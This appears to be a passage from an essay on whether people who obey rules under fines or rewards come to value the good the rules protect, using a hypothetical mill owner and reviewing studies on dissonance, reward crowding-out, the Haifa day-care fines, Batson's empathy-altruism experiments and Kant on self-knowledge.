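An owner who obeys a rule under threat of a ruinous fine can easily explain her obedience. If the fine is small, she might wonder why she obeys and conclude that she must think the rule is right. Some psychologists expected this because of Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts or actions conflict, and may change their attitudes to reduce the discomfort.

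Jonathan Freedman tested the idea in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He showed boys aged about seven to nine an expensive battery-powered robot among some duller toys, and told them that it was wrong to play with the robot. He also told half of them that he would be very angry and would have to do something about it if they disobeyed. He then left each boy alone with the toys for a few minutes, and hardly any boy touched the robot. Several weeks later, a different adult let the boys play with whatever they liked and did not repeat the threat. Each group had about twenty boys. About a third of those who had only been told it was wrong now played with the robot, compared with at least two-thirds of those who had also been threatened.

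In two further groups, Freedman stayed in the room during the first session, so the boys had no real chance to disobey. In these groups, the strength of the threat made no clear difference to how they behaved later. This supports his view that resisting temptation without a strong outside reason was what mattered.

But the boys may have come to accept the rule, or they may simply have lost interest in the robot. In an earlier experiment with 22 nursery-school children, mild threats were more likely than severe ones to make children think less of a forbidden toy. More importantly, Freedman's rule didn't protect anyone, so the boys, like the inspector who faithfully measures chalk, had no good to value.

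Mark Lepper's 1973 study bears more directly on morality. He found that children who had resisted a toy under a mild threat cheated less in a game three weeks later than those who had resisted under a severe one. Mere loss of interest in the toy would not easily explain why they were more honest. Still, a child can refrain from cheating at a game while caring very little about the other players.

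The forbidden-toy experiment seems to have no large modern replication, but researchers have retested a related design for adults, as Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe in *Cognitive Dissonance*. In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and others asked students to write essays in favour of higher tuition fees, which the students opposed. Some were told that they were free to refuse, while others were just told to write. Nearly 4,900 people took part in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

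Both groups moved about one point on a nine-point scale towards the view they had defended, with no meaningful difference between them. A third group, who wrote about something neutral, changed less. Dissonance researchers had long expected attitudes to change more when people felt free, because those people couldn't blame outside pressure for what they wrote. Critics of the replication replied that students who felt freer did change more, whatever their instructions. The replication team answered that the critics had come up with this explanation after seeing the results.

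These results weaken the explanation that made Freedman's result seem likely to hold elsewhere, though they don't refute the result itself, since nobody threatened the students. They also mildly support the hope that required conduct can change minds, because even students who had no explicit choice shifted their views towards what they wrote. But arguing for a policy brings its merits to mind in a way that running a filter may not.

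### Rewards and interest

Rewards could also hinder valuing. In a typical experiment, some people are rewarded for doing puzzles and others are not. The experimenter then stops the rewards, leaves each person alone with the puzzles and some magazines, and secretly times how long they keep doing the puzzles. Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies of rewards and intrinsic motivation in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). They measured effects by *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results.

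| Reward or feedback | Effect on free-choice behaviour (*d*) | Effect on reported interest (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Reward for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Reward for doing well | −0.28 | not significant |
| Praise and other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

If the results follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 means there is about a 61% chance that a randomly chosen person from the rewarded group would spend less time on the puzzles than one from the unrewarded group, compared with 50% if rewards made no difference. For −0.15, the chance is about 54%. So rewards affected what people did somewhat more than what they said about it. Tangible rewards tended to reduce children's motivation more than college students'.

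Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger disputed the general conclusion before and after 1999, arguing that rewards do harm only under limited conditions, mainly when people already find a task interesting, expect a tangible reward and get it however well they do. For dull tasks, they found that rewards could even increase interest. Later pooled analyses have again found that expected, tangible rewards reduce free-choice behaviour, so the basic effect has held up better than many from that period. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, which covers forty years of research, found that incentives and intrinsic motivation don't necessarily work against each other. Intrinsic motivation better predicted how well people did a task, and incentives better predicted how much they did. In *The role of rewards in motivation*, Bardach and Murayama later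 reviewed the dispute over rewarding students and tried to go beyond asking whether rewards help or harm.

These experiments measure interest in a task. Hardly anyone enjoys changing a filter, so there is little enjoyment for a payment to reduce. And if an owner did enjoy it, a payment might make it less enjoyable without making her care any less about the villagers. To show that rewards make people value a moral good less, researchers would need to study a task that people do for someone else's sake.

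### Fines for late parents

A well-known field study of fines comes closer, because punctual parents spare a teacher from working late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any children whose parents were late. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then a little under three dollars, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The owner, not the teacher who stayed, kept the money. In the seventeenth week, these centres dropped the fine without explanation.

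The averages below come from the published figures for each centre.

| Period | Late arrivals per week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Many people take this to show that the fine destroyed the parents' consideration for the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini offer an explanation of that sort. At first, parents may have seen a teacher who stayed late as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once there was a fine, they saw her time as a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini have to assume that parents also followed a rule, "Once a commodity, always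 a commodity".

But Gneezy and Rustichini give another explanation in which the parents are selfish throughout. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have worried that the centre would expel their child. They then learned from the small fine that the owner was mild and unlikely to do anything worse. Removing the fine didn't make her seem any more severe. On this account, the parents never valued the teachers' time, and were late more often because they had less to fear. Gneezy and Rustichini say that they can't rule out either explanation.

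They also mention a third possibility. One late parent makes a teacher stay, but a second adds almost nothing to her burden. So once some parents started coming late, even a fairly considerate parent might have seen less reason to hurry.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a short follow-up, reports a similar experiment in ten centres over eighteen weeks. This time the managers agreed that the economist Ariel Rubinstein could telephone them to check. Late arrivals again rose under a fine of 10 shekels, and rose further when it ended. The study also recorded each family separately, and the increase was greater in families who had been late more often before the fine. If the fine mainly removed parents' consideration for the teachers, we might expect the largest change among those who had been most careful to be punctual. The pattern fits rather better with the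 explanation that some parents had always wanted to come late and now dared to. It isn't conclusive, because families with difficult jobs also have more occasions to be late.

Independent support is weaker. When other researchers asked people in online surveys to imagine the day-care situation, they said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would be late as often as before once it ended. People may not predict their own behavior well, so this doesn't show that the Haifa results were wrong.

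Relief from guilt is a popular explanation of the Haifa results, but it works only if the relief is quite strong. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) presents a model in which paying a charge eases some buyers' guilt, but only by a share of the amount they pay. Suppose that coming late is worth 15 shekels to a parent, but the guilt would be as bad for him as losing 25, so he is punctual. If a fine of 10 eases his guilt by 6, being late now means guilt equivalent to 19 shekels plus the fine, or 29 in all, which gives him even more reason to be on time. The paper accordingly says that its model can't explain the Haifa result. The fine would make him late only if it removed most of his guilt at once. If it removed all of it, for example, he would be paying 10 shekels for something worth 15 to him. So relief from guilt explains the results only if parents stop seeing lateness as wrong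 at all, rather than merely feeling that they have made up for it.

Evidence from other areas suggests that incentives sometimes, but not always, weaken people's willingness to do good. Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, found this effect on donations, and other researchers replicated it in 2024. Experiments on paying land users to protect nature had produced mixed results when Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) set out to combine them in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*. The worry is that people who started conserving for money may do less than before once the payments end. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* notes that early studies often found harmful effects, but that in many cases incentives do get people to do more good.

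It also warns that an incentive for one good activity may draw people away from others. An owner who gets a bonus for every month of clean discharge might run her filter faithfully and have her best discharge records yet, but stop repairing the village wells. She might stop because the bonus had weakened her concern for the villagers, or just because she didn't have time for both.

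## Telling from conduct whether a good is valued for itself

Most studies of incentives record what people do, such as how late parents arrive, and infer from this what they care about. This is difficult with the mill owners because the fearful owner and the benevolent owner make the same choices as long as the inspectors keep coming.

### One choice and two possible motives

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s. If a shopper could afford either tea or coffee and buys tea, economists can conclude that she prefers tea without having to ask her why.

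A mill owner who runs her filter keeps the villagers well and avoids a fine. Her choice shows that she prefers these two outcomes together to the money she would save by dumping, but it doesn't show which of them she wants.

Let *H* be the most she would pay each year to keep the villagers well, and *F* her expected fine. As before, she runs the filter when *H* and *F* add up to more than its cost of 20,000. If *F* is 30,000, she runs it even if *H* is zero. We learn nothing more about *H* by watching her for ten years instead of one if nothing else changes. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, compare inferring a goal from a single piece of behaviour to solving "one equation with two unknowns". If she still runs the filter when *F* drops to 10,000, *H* must be more than 10,000, and if she still runs it when *F* drops to zero, *H* must be more than 20,000.

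Even then, we don't know whether she would pay out of concern for the villagers or, like the employer, because she needs healthy workers. To tell which, we would have to see what she does when her need for workers changes.

Batson and Shaw therefore recommend listing the goals a person might have, then watching what she does when she can reach one without the others. In their example, Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to her rich colleague Frank. He wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime, she gets two tickets from her father, and she walks coolly past Frank to invite John.

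### Removing the penalty

The simplest change at the mill would be to close the inspectorate. If the owner switches off her filter the next morning, the fine was probably what kept it running, although she may still care enough about the villagers to pay part of the cost. If she keeps it running, the fine wasn't her only reason, but she may be afraid of her neighbours' scorn or may have already paid for the filter until the end of the year.

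She may also doubt that the penalty has gone. If she suspects that someone is secretly recording her discharges and will fine her later, she may still have a selfish reason to keep filtering. If the government announces a one-month trial without inspections, a fearful owner will probably be very careful that month. Good conduct during a test is therefore weak evidence of concern unless the person believes that nobody is watching. Bad conduct is stronger evidence of a lack of concern, especially from someone who suspects a test.

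Another problem is that removing a penalty may change the person. In Haifa, parents didn't become as punctual as they had been when the day-care centres dropped the fine, so someone who watched them only afterwards would have misjudged how they behaved before the fine. At the mill, an owner might conclude from the inspectorate's closure that the waste is harmless, and even a benevolent owner who believed this would switch off her filter.

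Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if the conditions that should reveal it make it disappear. A safety switch may cut the current in a live wire the moment someone touches it, so a person who feels nothing can't conclude that the wire was dead. Similarly, an owner may value the villagers' health but stop when the closure leads her to think it is no longer her business. Or, with the inspectors gone, she may realise that the village now depends on her and begin to care. In both cases, the test shows what she values after the closure, which may not be what she valued before it.

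### Cheaper escapes and uncovered dangers

Another test is to keep the penalty but offer the owner a cheaper way to avoid it. Suppose the government sells exemptions from the fine for 5,000 a year. The fearful owner will buy one and switch off her filter, which saves her 15,000. A benevolent owner might also buy one, in case of accidents, but she will keep her filter running.

If the test is to offer an owner a way out of the rule against dumping, the way out needs to be legal. An owner who refuses to bribe an inspector may be acting from honesty or fear of prison rather than concern for the villagers. She may take even a legal exemption as a sign that the government doesn't mind a little dumping, so this test can change people as well.

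In a third test, the rule stays the same, but something it doesn't cover threatens the villagers' health, as the bad well did. An owner who pays for repairs isn't trying to avoid the fine, but she may want the villagers' gratitude. Batson and Shaw point out that someone whose ultimate goal is another person's welfare should be just as satisfied if somebody else provides effective help. So if a charity offers to mend the well and the owner is annoyed, she probably wanted to be thanked. The employer would be as pleased by the offer as the benevolent owner, so their reactions don't distinguish them.

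An owner who does nothing about the well may not care, but she may also be short of money, or think the village needs a doctor more urgently. Her failure to help is strong evidence that she doesn't care only if she knows about the well, could easily afford to mend it and has no better use for the money.

### Watching someone get electric shocks

In a series of experiments on why people help, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson gave some participants an easy way to avoid seeing someone suffer without helping. He distinguishes personal distress, in which people who see suffering feel anxious or upset, from empathy, in which they feel sympathy, compassion or tenderness. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to help the other person. The most common egoistic reply is that empathy is itself unpleasant, and people help to stop feeling it.

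If the reply is right, people who feel empathy should help less when they can leave. In a typical experiment, participants watched a "worker" who seemed to be reacting badly to electric shocks, and could then take the remaining shocks themselves. Some learned that if they refused, they would have to keep watching (difficult escape). Others learned that if they refused, they wouldn't see any more (easy escape).

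One of the first of these experiments, published in 1981, involved 44 women, 11 in each condition. They believed they were watching another student, Elaine. To raise or lower their empathy for her, the experimenters led them to think that her values and interests were like or unlike their own. The table shows how many offered to take her place.

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
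| High empathy | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The women with low empathy behaved rather like the fearful owner when she can buy an exemption. Most of them helped when refusing meant more watching, but few did when they could leave. The women with high empathy mostly helped either way. The groups were small, so the difference between 9 and 10 is not meaningful. But if the 12 women who helped when they could leave had been split at random between the two empathy groups, a gap as large as 2 against 10 would occur only about twice in a thousand times. Batson and Shaw report that more than half a dozen experiments of this kind produced the same pattern.

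These results count against the idea that people who feel empathy help only to get away from an unpleasant sight. But people who leave the laboratory without helping may still feel guilty later, so those who helped may have done so to avoid guilt.

### Ruling out guilt and disapproval

Batson and others tested these further explanations by removing one possible selfish benefit at a time. To test for fear of disapproval, Jim Fultz and colleagues gave women students a chance to help a lonely young woman, and led some of them to believe that nobody would know if they refused. In two studies published in 1986, students who felt more empathy helped more, even when they thought their refusal would be secret.

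Guilt is harder to remove, because people take it with them. Batson and colleagues tried to provide good excuses for not helping, and published three such studies in 1988:

- In one, participants could pledge time to help a young woman, and the pledge form showed how others had responded. Some saw that five of the seven people before them had pledged, and others saw that only two had. With low empathy, participants helped less when most others had refused. With high empathy, they helped a lot in both cases.
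- In another, participants could work on a task that earned them raffle tickets for a $30 prize or on one that spared someone electric shocks. Some could tell themselves that they had picked the selfish task because most people preferred it, for instance because it used numbers rather than letters. This excuse didn't remove the effect of empathy either.
- In the third, people who volunteered to take someone's shocks first had to pass a qualifying test. Some heard that most students failed it, so they could volunteer, make little effort and fail without blame. Participants with low empathy did worse when they thought the test was hard, while those with high empathy did better.

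The third study is the most persuasive because it measured effort as well as willingness. A mill owner who wants only a clear conscience, for example, might apply for a permit to repair the well and be relieved when the council refuses it, while one who wants the villagers to be healthy would appeal the refusal.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed another egoistic explanation, that empathy makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. Kyle Smith and colleagues proposed a further one, that people help in order to share the other person's joy. If so, they should help only if they expect to hear how things turned out. Batson's group tested both explanations in experiments published in 1989 and 1991, and concluded that neither explained the results.

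### Cialdini's rival account

In 1997, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues raised a problem with this strategy in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. If one experiment shows that guilt doesn't explain helping, and another shows that sadness doesn't, sadness could still have motivated helping in the first and guilt in the second. To rule out egoism in general, researchers would have to control for several selfish motives at once.

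Cialdini and colleagues also proposed a new explanation for helping. When people take someone else's point of view or feel close to her, they may come to see part of themselves in her, a feeling the researchers call "oneness". If oneness makes people help, the helping is partly directed at the self and so isn't selfless.

In the first of three studies, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They then imagined that this person had just been evicted and chose how much help they would give, from none to costly help with housing. They also rated their empathy, distress, sadness and sense of oneness with the person. Across the three studies, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account.

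This is weaker evidence against altruism than it appears. The students were saying what they would do, whereas Batson's participants thought they were volunteering to take real shocks. And someone who says she feels "at one" with her sister may just mean that she loves her. If so, the oneness scale may measure the same concern that oneness is supposed to replace as an explanation of helping.

Even if oneness explains the helping, it's unclear whether that makes the helping selfish. Cialdini and colleagues say that people who feel oneness don't confuse their bodies or circumstances with the other person's. A woman who offers her evicted brother a bed knows that he is the one without a home, and she wants to improve his situation. She resembles the mother whose interests include her son's recovery. If she couldn't distinguish her welfare from his, her motive would be no more egoistic than altruistic,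 because both terms assume two separate people.

Batson and colleagues answered in the same year with two experiments in which empathy increased helping and a merging of self and other didn't explain the increase. The dispute is unresolved, but Cialdini's group say that even some champions of egoism had conceded there was credible evidence of selflessness, and each egoistic explanation has had to be more elaborate than the one before. On balance, the experiments make it likely that people sometimes help others for the others' own sake.

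In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson asks only whether we can ever care about another person's welfare as an ultimate goal. In a reply to a comment published by the National Humanities Center (2009), he says that much helping is clearly not altruistic, and that there may be sources of altruism besides empathy. So his experiments make the benevolent owner a realistic character, but they don't show whether any particular mill owner is like her. They also measure a motive that may last only an afternoon, and valuing lasts longer.

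### Relief and attention

An observer can also look at how a person feels when the good is lost or saved without her doing anything. In another study from 1988, participants expected to be able to save someone from electric shocks without sacrificing anything themselves. Some then learned that they wouldn't be able to help, and some learned that the shocks had been cancelled by chance.

If people with empathy help because they want to feel proud of it, losing the chance to help should disappoint them, even if the other person is safe. But in this study, their mood improved whenever the other person escaped the shocks, whoever or whatever was responsible. It improved less only when the threat remained and they could do nothing about it. Participants with low empathy didn't show this pattern.

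Suppose a flood scours the river clean overnight, or another mill pays to end an outbreak of fever. A benevolent owner will be glad even though she gets no credit, while an owner who wanted to be the village's rescuer may feel cheated. But the employer will also be glad, because she has her workers back, so relief doesn't distinguish her from the benevolent owner. Relief is also easy to fake, and the participants in the experiment reported their own moods.

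People find it harder to fake what they notice. In a further study from 1988, participants heard about a young woman whose parents had died in a car accident and who was struggling to keep her younger brother and sister. While deciding whether to help her, they named the colours of printed words as fast as they could. People are slower to name the colour of a word when its meaning is already on their minds. Some of the words related to the woman's situation ("loss", "adopt"), some to rewards ("proud", "praise") and some to punishment ("guilt", "shame").

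Among participants with high empathy, those who were slower on the words about the woman were more likely to help. Being slower on the words about rewards or punishments didn't go with more helping. This suggests that they were thinking about her rather than about how they would feel afterwards.

But attention shows only what someone is thinking about, not why. A fearful owner who has just poisoned the river may think about sick villagers all day because any of them could give evidence against her. Attention over a longer period may reveal more. If an owner reads every report on her own discharges but never opens the clinic's reports, that suggests she is more worried about being caught than about the villagers' health.

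### Agreeing before asking the price

If you ask two colleagues to proofread a paper, one may agree at once and the other may ask how long it is. You will probably trust the first more, even if both do the work. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses a mathematical model to explain why.

Two players meet repeatedly. In each round, the first player decides whether to open an envelope to learn how much she would get by defecting, meaning letting the other player down. She then decides whether to cooperate. The second player sees both decisions and chooses whether to continue the relationship. The temptation to defect is usually low but occasionally very high.

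Suppose the villagers own the mill's site and renew the owner's lease each year. The model needs these quantities:

- *a* is what the owner makes in a year when she runs her filter, say 10,000.
- *c*ₗ is what she makes in an ordinary year if she dumps instead, say 20,000.
- *c*ₕ is what she makes by dumping in an exceptional year, when she has a huge order to fill, say 400,000.
- *p* is the chance that a year is ordinary, say 90%.
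- *w* is the chance that the arrangement lasts another year if the villagers want it to, say 90%.

An owner who always filters can expect the arrangement to last ten years on average, so she expects *a*/(1 − *w*) = 100,000 in all. Suppose the villagers end the lease if she so much as opens the envelope. If she opens it, she will lose the lease whatever she does next, so she might as well dump. That would give her *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ on average. She therefore has no reason to look as long as

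*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ.

The right-hand side is 0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 400,000 = 58,000, which is less than 100,000, so she does best to filter without looking. This is an equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

If the villagers let her look and end the lease only when she dumps, she will cooperate in every year only if *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ. Here *a*/(1 − *w*) is 100,000 and *c*ₕ is 400,000, so she will dump when an exceptional year comes. By filtering in ordinary years and dumping in the first exceptional one, she can expect about 258,000.

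If the villagers gain 10,000 in a year when she filters and lose 200,000 in a year when she dumps, they lose an average of 11,000 a year with an owner like this (0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 200,000 = −11,000). They would be better off with no mill, so it makes sense to get rid of an owner who looks, even if she has filtered every year so far.

Whether she looks matters only when the temptations are neither too small nor too large relative to the value of the lease. If the chance of another year were 98%, the lease would be worth 500,000, and she would filter in exceptional years even after looking. If it were 80%, the lease would be worth only 50,000, and even the threat of losing it for looking wouldn't make her filter every year. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut you out of a deal. If he would gain little from doing so compared with keeping the partnership,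 you needn't mind that he calculates.

People rarely go through this reasoning. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which players copy successful strategies, and found that not looking could spread without anyone working out why it benefits them. They suggest that this is why considering certain trade-offs, such as selling a child, seems wrong in itself. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the same idea to people who interact only once.

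Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible, because people who think only about the benefits to others earn trust that makes up for what they sacrifice. However, the owner's payoffs in the model include only her own gains and losses, and the harm to the villagers affects only their decision about the lease. A purely self-interested owner would therefore refuse to look if the villagers punished looking, so refusing can be another kind of compliance. Evolution or learning might keep people from looking by giving them real concern, but a strong habit would have the same effect.

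The sign fails in the other direction too. A benevolent owner might ask what a new filter costs because she wants to know whether the same money would save more villagers if spent on a doctor. Hoffman and colleagues make a similar distinction about politicians. We want them to consider how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect their chances of re-election. So it matters whether a person is checking the consequences for herself or for others, as well as whether she checks at all.

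The villagers also have to be able to tell whether she looks. Hoffman and colleagues assume that people can't look while seeming not to, because signs such as hesitation, blushing and the questions they ask give them away. That is reasonable when you ask someone for a favour face to face, but much less so when a mill owner is alone in her office with the accounts.

### Knowing one's own motives

On Kant's view, even the owner can't settle the matter by asking herself why she runs the filter. In the *Groundwork*, he says that even when we examine ourselves carefully and find no motive but duty, we can't be certain that a hidden impulse of self-love wasn't the real cause. He adds that we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have. Yet in *The Metaphysics of Morals* he says we have a duty to know our own hearts and to ask whether the source of our actions is pure.

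Kant also held that we can't have a duty to do what is impossible, so this duty is in doubt if we can never know our motives. Some psychological research suggests that we can't. In studies that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed in 1977, an item's position in a display affected whether people chose it, but they gave other reasons for their choices. In later experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly replaced what people had chosen with the alternative, and many people then gave reasons for choosing the thing they had rejected.

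*Scepticism About Self-Knowledge of Motives* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, argues that such evidence shows less than sceptics think. Sceptics assume that each action has just one real cause, which the article calls "the myth of the one true motive". A shopper may choose a pair of stockings partly because it is on the right and partly because it looks nicest to her. If she then says she chose it for its looks, her explanation is correct but incomplete. An unconscious influence may also work through the motive she reports, for example by making the stockings on the right look nicer.

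This reply doesn't work for choice blindness, because a reason for the rejected option can't have caused the original choice. The article answers that people seldom face such elaborate trickery outside a laboratory, so these experiments may not tell us much about ordinary life. It concludes that knowing our motives is difficult but possible, so we still have a duty to know them. It also points out that we don't have to rely on introspection under time pressure, since we can keep a diary, talk to a therapist or ask our friends.

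The argument is convincing, but it sets a low standard for knowing one's motives. An owner only has to identify, and not by luck, something that helped to cause her action. She may know that the villagers' health is one of her reasons for running the filter without knowing whether it would be enough to keep her running it if there were no fine. This was part of Kant's worry, since a person who is right about having a good motive may still be wrong about how much it influences what she does.

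To find that out, she needs much the same evidence as everyone else. She can remember what she did the year the inspector was ill, or notice whether she opens the clinic's reports. She has some advantages, because she knows whether she thought anyone was watching and can recall thoughts she never told anyone. But she also wants a flattering answer more than most observers do. If a friend says that she mentions the villagers only when the inspector is due, she should probably take that seriously.
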